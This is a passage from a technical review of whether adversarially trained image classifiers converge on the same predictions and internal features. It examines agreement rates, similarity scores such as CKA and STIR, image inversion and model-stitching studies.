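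The spread might also come partly from differences in accuracy. On ImageNet, the gap between the most and least accurate networks grows from 8.1 percentage points at ε = 0 to 16.6 at ε = 3. Two networks with very different accuracies will probably also differ in how much probability they give to the correct class, and that alone raises the divergence. Plotting each pair's divergence against its accuracy gap would show how much of the spread this explains.

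"Does not converge" therefore means a falling average for agreement and scattered scores for divergence. Both results are for ordinary images. On images altered to contain mainly the features that one network uses, predictions become more alike as ε rises.

### Does lower accuracy explain the fall?

Lower accuracy can reduce agreement between two networks in two ways. It can widen the gap between their accuracies, which lowers the maximum possible agreement, or it can cause both to misclassify more images, on which they can make different mistakes.

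In the study's appendix, Klabunde and colleagues plot the observed agreement against the highest and lowest agreement possible given the networks' accuracies. They add two reference levels from earlier work on ensembles, one for networks whose predictions are unrelated and one for networks whose predictions match except for random flips. Observed agreement is well below the highest possible level, so the wider accuracy gaps did not force it down.

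The table below shows the average floor and ceiling over every possible pair, calculated from the clean accuracies that the study lists.

| Dataset | ε | Networks | Pairs | Average clean accuracy | Average floor | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 | 7 | 21 | 75.6% | 51.1% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 5 | 10 | 72.7% | 45.3% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 92.2% |
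| ImageNet | 1 | 7 | 21 | 68.7% | 37.3% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 7 | 21 | 63.0% | 26.1% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 81.3% | 62.7% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet100 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 40.9% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 88.0% | 76.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, the average ceiling drops by less than four points between ε = 0 and ε = 3. Seven networks whose predictions differed only as much as their accuracies required would still agree on about 93% of images. The ceiling matters more on CIFAR-10, where it drops by seven and a half points. At ε = 1, the listed accuracies of ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-50 are 86.1% and 57.5%, so these two could agree on at most 71.3% of images.

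The general loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss as an explanation for lower agreement. The share of images that two networks both classify correctly cannot exceed the weaker network's accuracy. On ImageNet, this limits the average share for a pair to 74% at ε = 0 and 60% at ε = 3. To keep the same agreement rate, the networks' correct answers would have to overlap more, or the networks would have to give the same wrong answer on many more images. The second would be difficult because each image has 999 wrong classes. Klabunde and colleagues note elsewhere in the study that lower accuracy typically lowers agreement because predictions can vary among the false classes.

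Less accurate classifiers can still make the same predictions, however. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that repeated runs of a fully deterministic training procedure would always give the same predictions, whatever their accuracy.

The appendix also shows that observed agreement *rises* with ε when measured against the range between the floor and the ceiling, which complicates the main result. Klabunde and colleagues reasonably give this little weight because the floor describes such an unlikely situation. The table suggests another reason to do so. Between ε = 0 and ε = 3, the ImageNet floor drops by 25 points and the ceiling hardly moves, so agreement can fall a long way and still end up higher in the range.

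Suppose, for illustration, that average agreement on ImageNet was 80% at ε = 0, which is 63% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. At ε = 3, the same relative score requires agreement of about 68%, so agreement could fall by 11 points, to 69%, and the score would still rise. If we replace the floor with the level expected from independent errors, which falls from 57% to 40%, keeping the score unchanged requires agreement of about 70%. The same fall to 69% would then lower the score.

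Robust networks do not make nearly identical predictions. Their agreement is so far below the maximum possible that no adjustment for accuracy changes this conclusion. Whether they become less alike as ε rises depends on the measure. The raw agreement rate falls, but after adjusting for accuracy, one could reasonably conclude that their similarity stays the same or increases slightly.

Klabunde and colleagues do not report error consistency or misclassification agreement, which would help settle this. The three ImageNet networks with closely matched accuracies, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50-2, would make a good test because their average ceiling stays above 99% at both ε = 0 and ε = 3. If their agreement also fell, the accuracy gap could not be the reason, but the drop in their average accuracy from 77% to 66% still could be.

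### Networks with unexpected accuracies

Clean accuracy normally falls as the training ε rises. Two of the ImageNet networks break this pattern badly:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.3% | 59.7% | 72.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.4% | not listed | 60.1% | 66.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, for comparison | 77.0% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 66.9% |

ResNeXt-50 is almost 13 points less accurate at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, although it was trained against a weaker attack. DenseNet-161 is six points less accurate at ε = 1 than at ε = 3. These two training runs may have gone wrong, or the list may contain errors. Either way, the networks could have a large effect, since ResNeXt-50 belongs to five of the 15 possible pairs at ε = 0.5 and DenseNet-161 to six of the 21 at ε = 1. Leaving them out raises the average ceiling from 92.2% to 94.2% at ε = 0.5 and from 92.9% to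 94.0% at ε = 1.

The most reliable comparison on ImageNet is therefore between ε = 0 and ε = 3, because both levels have the same seven architectures and no clean accuracy at either level looks anomalous. The shape of the curve between them is much less reliable.

On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracies range from 81.5% to 94.2% even without adversarial training. The widest network, with 221 million weights, is about 11 points less accurate than ResNet-18, with 11 million. At ε = 1 the range is 57.5% to 86.1%, so the models being compared differ in accuracy even more than on ImageNet.

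The CIFAR-10 clean accuracies listed for ResNet-18 are also out of order. They are 93.2% at ε = 0, 81.9% at ε = 0.25, 90.3% at ε = 0.5 and 86.1% at ε = 1. The last three seem to be mislabelled, because accuracy would fall steadily, as it does for the other six networks, if they were 90.3%, 86.1% and 81.9%. If the mistake is only in the printed list, the agreement results are unaffected, but if it is in the files used for the comparison, some pairs contained networks trained at different levels.

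Networks trained at the same ε aren't necessarily equally robust either. The study gives the size of the test attack only for the networks trained at ε = 0, so its robust accuracies for the other networks are hard to interpret. Among those trained at ε = 3, the attack lowers the accuracy of Wide ResNet-50-2 by about three points and that of the version twice as wide by more than 24. The two may have faced different attacks, so we can't tell whether the wider network is less robust.

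### Architecture or chance?

The study lists one network for each architecture and level and does not mention repeated training runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from architecture. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 would also disagree on some images if they started from different random weights or were given the training images in a different order. Every pair in the comparison differs in these random choices as well as in architecture.

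The distinction matters for the modified universality hypothesis, under which neither architecture nor random starting weights should make a difference. If two robust copies of ResNet-50 disagreed almost as often as a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, the hypothesis would be right that architecture has little influence but wrong about starting weights. The disagreement would come from chance, and an interpretability researcher would face it even after settling on a single architecture. If copies of one architecture agreed closely, architecture would be the main cause of the disagreement between different networks. Training models with a few extra seeds at ε = 0 and ε = 3 would be enough for a first answer.

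There is little direct evidence on this question. Researchers have trained robust networks from several seeds, but have mostly compared properties other than predictions. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) used pairs of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and found that adversarial training made the representations in each pair insensitive to more of the same changes to an image.

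*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures something closer to the classifier's output. It covers ordinary and robust networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with five seeds per training method. The researchers measured how many independent directions lead from an image to a nearby decision boundary, and how far away the boundary is. Both measurements were similar across seeds, and the distance varied less across seeds for a given image than across images for a given seed. But two networks can have boundaries that are equally far from an image and in different places. The networks would classify the images between those boundaries differently, and the experiment did not count these images.

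In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared the decisions of 52 models, five of them adversarially trained, on individual images from 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. Most models made errors on the same images, even when they were trained by very different methods. Shared errors among robust models are therefore weak evidence that robust training makes predictions more alike. The five robust models are all ResNet-50s with different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, so comparing them doesn't test whether different architectures agree at the same ε.

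Geirhos and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training made these models more vulnerable to random image degradations. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Agreement on clean images may therefore poorly predict agreement on degraded ones, where the robust models are even less accurate.

### Removing one training example

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that the inputs easiest to attack also have very unstable predictions. If this instability comes from being close to a decision boundary, adversarial training should reduce it for the training examples, because it moves boundaries away from them. A new image may still be close to a boundary, so adversarial training may not make its prediction more reproducible.

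Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, found that adversarial training usually made predictions less reproducible. They asked how often one person's prediction changes when the developer removes a single other example from the training data. For a training set $S$ and a person $x$, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

$$\mathrm{LUF}(x)=\max_i\;\Pr\left[h_S(x)\neq h_{S\setminus i}(x)\right]$$

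where $h_S$ is the model trained on all of $S$ and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is the model trained without example $i$. The probability covers random choices in training. In their main experiments they removed that randomness by fixing the starting weights and making the computations deterministic, so each prediction either changed or did not.

Retraining the model without each example in turn would have taken too much computation, so the researchers did this for only 100 randomly chosen examples. They then counted the people whose prediction changed in at least one of the 100 new models. The score is therefore closer to ambiguity than to the disagreement between two models, and it can be much larger than the disagreement between any single pair.

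The experiments compared ordinary training with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that penalizes a network when its output changes under attack. The four datasets covered credit risk, income, brain recordings and pictures of clothing. In most cases adversarial training roughly doubled the share of unstable predictions, and on the German Credit dataset the share nearly tripled. The brain recordings were a partial exception, since TRADES increased instability but PGD did not.

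An accuracy loss of a point or two does not seem to explain these increases across datasets. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict a person's income bracket from census data, the unstable share rose from about 10% to about 25% under PGD, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%. On German Credit, accuracy fell by one point at most, though the exact ratio for that dataset is uncertain because it has only 1,000 people.

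Robustness itself may not cause the instability either. Black and Fredrikson also tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's predictions. Smoothing an already trained network had little effect on the share of unstable predictions. They tentatively suggest that adversarial training penalizes inconsistent predictions in every direction around each training example, which can make the boundary more sensitive to individual examples, even in regions far from them.

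These experiments held architecture and starting weights fixed, and they support the finding that robust training can increase disagreement. But the networks were small. The income model had one hidden layer of 200 units, and the largest image task had ten classes of clothing. Black and Fredrikson also measured the effect of changing the random seed, but only for ordinary networks. Changing the seed affected more people than removing one example did on two of the datasets, and fewer on two others.

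### Training on different samples

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, changed the training data much more drastically and followed the effect over many values of ε. They split a training set into two halves with no images in common, trained the same architecture on each half, and compared the two networks' probabilities on clean test images. This let them divide the average squared error into two parts:

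$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f_T(x)\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $f_T(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that a network trained on sample $T$ gives for input $x$, $\bar f(x)$ is the average of these lists over possible training samples, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many networks, and variance measures how far the predictions of individual networks fall from that average.

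With only two networks, whose probabilities for an image are $p$ and $q$, the variance estimate is $\tfrac12\|p-q\|^2$, because each lies half of $p-q$ from their average. It is 0 if the networks give identical probabilities and 1 if they are completely certain of different classes. Variance in this experiment therefore measures disagreement and is comparable to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The main experiments used L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a different residual network for each dataset and attack limits (ε) up to 16/255 or 20/255. Bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the error. Variance rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came near the smallest ε at which robust training error exceeded 2%, which Yu and colleagues treat as the point where the network can no longer fit its training images under attack. The same pattern appeared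 with L2 attacks on the two CIFAR datasets, with early stopping, and with a different loss function.

At low ε, these results suggest that more robust training makes separately trained networks less alike, which is consistent with the fall in agreement among Klabunde and colleagues' networks. At high ε, they suggest the opposite. A supporter of convergence could argue that networks trained with a large enough ε approach a common solution, and that the high bias shows this solution is inaccurate.

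A weakness of that argument is that variance, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, can be close to zero when two unsure networks choose different classes. Falling variance at high ε could therefore mean that the networks agree more often, or only that they have become less confident. An agreement rate for the same pairs would distinguish these two explanations.

Yu and colleagues also tested the common idea that adversarial training makes networks differ because it produces jagged boundaries. They drew 20 training points in a square, separated the two classes by a diagonal strip, and trained networks to keep their boundary outside a small box around each point. As the boxes grew, networks trained on two random samples had very different boundaries, and variance kept rising. In a 20-dimensional version of the task, variance rose and then fell, as it had for images. Two-dimensional sketches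 of boundaries can therefore be misleading at high ε, as can similar geometric explanations of the instability that Black and Fredrikson found.

The pattern also depends on the test images. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, networks trained with a small ε had lower variance than ordinary ones. On attacked images, the peak disappeared as the test attack grew stronger, and variance simply fell as the training ε rose. The same increase in training ε can therefore make networks more consistent with one another on altered images and less consistent on clean ones.

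It isn't clear where the ImageNet networks of Klabunde and colleagues would lie on the variance curve. They do not report training error under attack, and they compare networks with different architectures trained on the same images, whereas Yu and colleagues compare networks with the same architecture trained on non-overlapping sets of images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255, adding unlabelled images substantially reduced both bias and variance, so some of the disagreement between robust networks may come from having too few examples for a harder task.

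## Comparing the internal features of robust models

Researchers compare the features of two networks by giving both the same images and measuring how similar their representations are. The choice of images has turned out to affect the result more than the choice of formula.

### Scores for representational similarity

Two representations cannot be compared number by number. The tenth feature of a ResNet-50 has no particular connection with the tenth feature of a VGG-16, and the two networks don't even have the same number of features. Similarity scores therefore compare how each network arranges a whole set of images. For $N$ images, the activations of one network form a table $R$ with a row for each image and a column for each feature. The other network gives a table $R'$ with the same rows but its own columns. After subtracting each column's average, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)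 is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariances between the features of one network and those of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is high if pairs of images that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

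The 2022 evidence came largely from CKA. Klabunde and colleagues added three other scores in 2025, in case the result depended on the formula:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one table until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains, $\min_Q\|RQ-R'\|_F$. Klabunde and colleagues scale both tables to length 1 and convert the distance $d$ into a similarity of $(2-d)/2$. Since $d$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2$ for tables of that length, the similarity never falls below about 0.29.
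- Nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard similarity) finds the ten images closest to a given image in each network. It divides the number of images on both lists by the number on either list, and averages the result over all images. If the lists have five images in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, such as how the points join into clusters. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not whether two networks are very similar.

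All four scores are unaffected by differences in rotation, reflection, overall scale and position. CKA and Procrustes compare the arrangement of the whole set of images, while neighbour overlap compares only each image's nearest neighbours.

### Features that occur together

Earlier work had shown that correlations between images inflate similarity scores. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues showed that correlations between features within an image, such as an aeroplane's wings and cockpit, also inflate these scores. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, illustrates the problem using two imaginary networks, one with a feature that detects cat ears and the other with a feature that detects cat tails.

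Suppose one network's only feature detects cat ears and another's detects cat tails. Of 1,000 photographs, 95 show ears, 95 show a tail, and 90 of these show both. With one feature per network, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two features, or 0.89. Adding more photographs of cats would not lower this score, because ears and tails would still appear together. To distinguish the features, the comparison needs more photographs that show one without the other.

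### Image inversion

Jones and colleagues make such pictures by image inversion, a technique from earlier work on robust features. To invert an image through a network A:

1. Choose a target image $x$, such as a cat, and record its representation $R_A(x)$.
2. Choose a random seed image $s$ from a different class, such as a toucan.
3. Measure how far the seed's representation is from the target's, relative to the size of the target's representation:

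$$\frac{\|R_A(s)-R_A(x)\|_2}{\|R_A(x)\|_2}$$

4. Compute how this distance would change with each colour value of the seed, and alter the seed slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the image with the smallest distance.

Jones's published code takes 2,000 steps of length 1/8 and sets no practical limit on the total change. This produces an inverted image, which A represents in almost the same way as it represents the target. Thousands of such images form a dataset specific to A.

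The target would make the distance zero, but the search doesn't reach it because the search changes only what affects A's representation. If A detects only tails, the toucan gains a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. A network that detects only ears will then respond to the inverted image as it would to any toucan. If the seed were another cat, it would already have both ears and a tail, so the correlation between them would remain.

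In the example with 1,000 photographs, perfect inversion through the ear network would reduce CKA from 0.89 to about 0.01 if a tenth of the seeds for the other targets are cats. In the inverted images, ears would appear on animals without cat tails. Where the seed is a cat and the target is not, the ears would disappear and the tail would stay.

Klabunde and colleagues show a real example, in which a photograph of a fish is inverted through a VGG-16 and a DenseNet-161. With ordinary networks, the inverted images look almost exactly like the seed. With networks trained at ε = 3, they contain the fins and texture of the fish, but not the dark background of the target photograph. Many different images would have the same representation in A, and the search finds only one near the seed. For an ordinary network, the match may depend on faint patterns that seldom affect the network's representations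 of real photographs.

### The 2022 evidence for convergence

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between architectures was 0.67 on ordinary validation images but much lower on inverted images. This means that much of the apparent similarity came from features that happen to occur together.

Making one architecture more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other was. The similarity between a robust and an ordinary network depended on which of the two was used to make the inverted images.

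Nanda, Speicher and colleagues developed a related score at about the same time, in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation the same. Their score, STIR, measures how far the invariances of network A are also invariances of network B. They start from random noise instead of a photograph, and alter it until A represents it almost as it represents a real image. They do this for a whole set of images $X$ to get a set $X'$, and then compare B's representations of the two sets:

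$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)=\text{average of }\;\mathrm{CKA}\big(R_B(X),\,R_B(X')\big)$$

The average covers several sets $X'$. Jones and colleagues compare A with B on the inverted images, so a low score can come from different invariances or from a different arrangement of the same features. STIR compares B with itself, so its score depends only on the invariances. Jones describes the two methods as the same metric despite this difference.

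Nanda and colleagues tested STIR on pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The robust ones used ε = 1.

| Pair | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same class on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% |
| Both robust | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| One of each, images inverted through the ordinary network | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |
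| One of each, images inverted through the robust network | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |

The two ordinary networks often differ in their invariances, even though their CKA is very high. When one of them represents an inverted image almost identically to the original, the other often represents the two differently. In this experiment, robust training made the networks share far more invariances but did not make them arrange real photographs more similarly. The robust pair's CKA on ordinary images was slightly lower than the ordinary pair's.

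The last two rows show the same kind of asymmetry that Jones and colleagues found. An image inverted through a robust network contains visible parts of the target, and an ordinary network responds to many of them. But the patterns produced by inverting an image through an ordinary network usually have little effect on a robust one.

Adversarially trained networks with different architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19) also shared many invariances. Adversarial training even raised shared invariance between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

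STIR scores were much lower when the training methods differed. Nanda and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks, one each with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that treats misclassified examples differently. The networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between them was about 0.5 across the layers, compared with more than 0.9 for two networks that both used standard adversarial training. The networks trained with standard adversarial training and TRADES matched each other better than either matched the MART network.

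This is a serious limit on the modified universality hypothesis. Its supporters could reply that the hypothesis covers different learning settings but not different loss functions. Even so, a researcher who studies one robust network cannot assume that the findings apply to an equally robust network from another laboratory. The 2025 re-test cannot settle the matter, because its networks were trained with nearly identical methods.

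A recent experiment with much smaller networks also found that robust accuracy is a poor guide to a network's representation. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 robust and three ordinary networks on handwritten digits, using three kinds of single-step attack. Of the three robust groups, the one that lost the least accuracy to its own training attack had the least stable representations. At the largest ε, only 30% of attacked images still had their original version among their ten nearest neighbours.

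Part of this reversal arises because the networks with the best scores had faced an easier attack. At the same nominal ε, one attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, while another lowered it by less than 6. The result suggests that comparing networks by robust accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't provide an estimate for ImageNet, because the networks had only two hidden layers and 1,000 training images.

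### The 2025 re-test on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet and extended it to ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, using all four similarity scores on both ordinary and inverted images. For inverted images, they compared each pair of networks twice, once with each network's own set. They then tested for a rank correlation between similarity and ε, meaning a tendency for one to rise with the other, though not necessarily in a straight line.

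| Training data | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rises with ε | Rises with ε |
| ImageNet100 | High, but only neighbour overlap correlates significantly with ε | Rises with ε |
| CIFAR-10 | Lower, and only neighbour overlap correlates significantly with ε | Rises with ε |

On ImageNet, the new scores confirmed the main claim of the 2022 paper, so the trend was not an artefact of CKA, although some scores gave lower absolute similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported. Increasing the number of neighbours from 10 to 100 or 500 raised the overlap but left the trend much the same.

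On the other two datasets, more robust networks did not reliably have more similar representations of ordinary images. The evidence from ImageNet100 is fairly weak, because there were only six pairs of networks at each robustness level and similarity was already high without robust training. A modest rise in similarity could easily have gone undetected.

CIFAR-10 is a better test because it has 21 pairs at each level, but its networks vary widely in accuracy, as described in the previous section. A network with 57% clean accuracy may have unusual representations because it learned the task badly. This might also explain why similarity was low on CIFAR-10 when Nanda and colleagues found a CKA of 0.94 for two robust networks on the same dataset. Their two networks had the same architecture and training method, and were presumably about equally accurate.

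Nobody has shown why ImageNet gives a clearer trend. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models become more alike when their training data or tasks overlap more. That can't fully explain the clearer trend, since both networks in every pair had the same data and task. Perhaps separating 1,000 classes leaves less freedom in the choice of features than separating ten. One could test this by training the same architectures on ImageNet subsets with different numbers of classes but the same number of images.

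Klabunde and colleagues may also not have inverted their images thoroughly. Their appendix describes modifying each seed "in three steps", whereas Jones's code uses 2,000. Three steps of the size used in Jones's code could change an image by at most 0.375, an eighth of the change that networks trained at ε = 3 were trained to withstand. The fins in the published examples suggest that the steps were much larger or that the description is incomplete. If the search stopped early, the inverted images would keep too much of the seed, and the scores would partly measure how similarly two networks represent an ordinary seed image.

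### Why similarity on inverted images might rise anyway

The increase on inverted images is the most consistent result, but adversarial training could produce some of it without making networks converge on the same features. Inverting an image through an ordinary network changes it almost invisibly, and another network has no particular reason to respond to those changes. A robust network requires large, visible changes, such as added fins, that almost any competent classifier will respond to.

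On this account, inverted images make ordinary networks look more different than they are, and robust training removes this effect. Ordinary networks may already use many of the same visible features.

The comparison of training methods suggests that large, visible changes are not enough to make networks respond alike. Networks trained with TRADES and MART scored much lower together than two networks with standard adversarial training, although the networks were about equally robust. Robust networks therefore still differ in the visible features they use, and networks trained by the same method differ less.

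### Predictions on inverted images

Klabunde and colleagues also compared predictions on the inverted images. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the agreement rate and the similarity of the predicted probabilities rose with ε, while agreement on ordinary images fell over the same range. These results are compatible because the two kinds of image test different things.

Take an image $\tilde x$ that someone has made by inverting a target $x$ through network A. By design,

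$$R_A(\tilde x)\approx R_A(x)$$

so A will usually assign $\tilde x$ to the class it chose for $x$. If A and B are ordinary networks, $\tilde x$ looks almost exactly like the seed, and B will often choose the seed's class. The seed and the target come from different classes, so the networks disagree. Agreement on inverted images therefore starts low.

Now suppose that A and B are robust and share all their invariances. Then $R_B(\tilde x)\approx R_B(x)$, and B also repeats the class it chose for $x$. The networks agree about the inverted image exactly when they agreed about the original. So even perfectly shared invariances would raise agreement on inverted images only to about the level of agreement on ordinary images, not to 100%.

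In a hypothetical example, agreement on ordinary images might fall from 80% to 70% while agreement on inverted images rises from 10% to 50%. Both changes can happen together because the networks can increasingly respond to the same parts of a picture and still classify some pictures differently.

Networks A and B can agree more often on inverted images than on ordinary ones. Suppose B classifies the original image differently from A because of a background that A ignores. Inversion through A leaves out that background, so the two networks may agree on the inverted image. High agreement on inverted images can therefore hide disagreements on real photographs.

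### Early and late layers

The layers before the penultimate one do not all behave alike. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to track each layer through training. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and other residual networks on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, mostly against L∞ attacks.

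During robust training of a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, the first two of the three main blocks came close to their final representations after about ten of the 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The later layers took longer and could change sharply from one epoch to the next. Ordinary training was more stable, and robust training was less stable with larger values of ε.

Much of the late change in the representations coincided with overfitting, in which a network improves on its training images but not on new ones. From about epoch 30, the loss on attacked validation images rose while the training loss kept falling. The later layers moved away from their epoch-30 representations, but the early layers hardly changed. By the end, the network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images.

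If the later layers keep changing after the early ones have settled, two robust networks could share most of their processing but still pass different features to their classification layers, and so might disagree. When a developer stops training might then matter as much as the architecture. However, Cianfarani and colleagues followed individual networks and did not test whether stopping at different epochs changes how often two networks agree.

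When they compared robust networks of different widths on adversarial examples made for the widest one, similarity was generally high in the early layers and dropped towards the end. Nanda and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and found that shared invariance fell with depth in ordinary networks but stayed almost equally high in every layer of adversarially trained ones. The studies used different inputs, scores and networks, so they don't show whether width caused the difference in results.

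Layer-by-layer CKA scores between a network trained against L2 attacks and one trained against L∞ attacks were much like those between two networks trained against the same attack. This gives the hypothesis some support, but CKA on ordinary images was also 0.97 for two ordinary networks that shared few invariances. Repeating the comparison on inverted images would be useful.

Robust training also made distant layers *within* a network more alike. Ordinary networks usually have blocks of similar layers that differ from the layers outside the block, but these blocks faded as ε increased. Narrowing a network had a similar effect, which Cianfarani and colleagues take as a sign that robust training uses up more of a network's capacity. Robust networks might therefore resemble one another partly because they have less capacity left for the finer features that differ between ordinary networks.

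*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) extended this work to contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing pairs of images. It concluded that adversarial training moves representations towards a universal set, whatever the learning method. The main evidence is that each robust network represents an attacked image much as it represents the clean original. This shows that each network is stable, but it is not good evidence of convergence, because two stable networks can still have very different representations.

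### Joining two networks together

Model stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's features, which similarity scores don't measure. A researcher freezes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, then trains a small linear layer between them to convert A's features for B. If the combined network performs well, B's later layers can use A's features after this simple conversion.

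Jones and colleagues had stitched robust networks only at the penultimate layer and not measured robust accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched ResNet-18 networks at eight depths, mostly on CIFAR-10, and measured both clean and robust accuracy. They first trained the conversion on ordinary images.

Stitched networks kept their clean accuracy wherever they were joined, even when only one of the two networks was robust, but they often lost robust accuracy. Robust accuracy disappeared when the early layers came from an ordinary network and the join was past the first few layers. Even stitching a robust network to itself could make it much less robust while raising its clean accuracy. The features before the join were identical, so a single small linear layer changed the balance between accuracy and robustness.

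Balogh and Jelasity then trained the conversion on adversarial examples, which let them join two robust networks at any depth without losing much accuracy of either kind. Joining a robust network to an ordinary one mostly failed, although a robust network kept most of its robustness when its last few layers were replaced with those of an ordinary network.

They suggest that the last layers are interchangeable because the images have already formed clusters by class, which a linear conversion can easily match to other clusters. To test this, they stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 to one trained on photographs of house numbers, a task that also has ten classes but is otherwise unrelated. The last layers were still interchangeable, so successful stitching near the output is weak evidence that two networks use the same features.

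*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) later found a more general problem. A conversion trained for accuracy can produce activations unlike any the second network normally receives, and the combined network can still perform well. Such stitching can even fail to identify which layers of two networks correspond. The paper examines an alternative, direct matching, which trains the conversion to reproduce the second network's own activations.

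Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, brought image inversion into the test. They point to earlier experiments in which networks could be stitched together even though their developers had trained them to use different visual cues. To detect such cases, they replace the images used to train the conversion:

1. For each training image, they start from noise and make an image that the first network represents almost identically.
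2. They train the conversion on these new images, using the second network's own responses to them as the goal.
3. They test the combined network on ordinary images.

If the second network also represents the new images like the originals, the conversion should work as well as before. If it instead responds to them as it would to noise, those responses will be misleading and the combined network will do worse on real pictures. In this test, robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks were less alike than earlier stitching had suggested.

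The criticism weakens Balogh and Jelasity's positive results more than their negative ones. A forgiving test can make different networks look compatible, so the preserved clean accuracy is weak evidence of shared features, as are the successful joins between two robust networks. But if robustness disappears even in a forgiving test, robust and ordinary features probably do differ, unless something went wrong in training the conversion.

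## Why similar features need not give the same decision

Two robust networks can have similar features and still predict different classes. Robustness keeps a model's prediction constant only around inputs that the model already classifies correctly, and similarity scores compare features without measuring how the classification layers use them.

### What robustness requires of two models

Suppose model A is robustly correct on a share $r$ of some inputs, meaning that it gives the correct class at every point within ε of each of them. Model B is robustly correct on a share $s$ of the same inputs. These two groups of inputs must overlap by at least

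$$\max(0,\; r+s-1)$$

When two models are both robustly correct on an input, they give the correct class for every permitted change to it, so they agree on all of those changes. The minimum agreement this guarantees is calculated from robust accuracy in the same way as the earlier minimum was from clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy, so the new bound covers no more inputs than the earlier one, but it also covers every permitted change to them.

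If both models were robustly correct on 95% of inputs, they would have to agree everywhere within the perturbation limit around at least 90% of inputs. Real networks are much less robust. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a robust accuracy of 71% for a state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 method at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Two networks with that accuracy would have to agree around only 42% of inputs. Two networks with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured would not have to agree around any, because the two percentages add up to less than 100%. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the true guarantee may be weaker.

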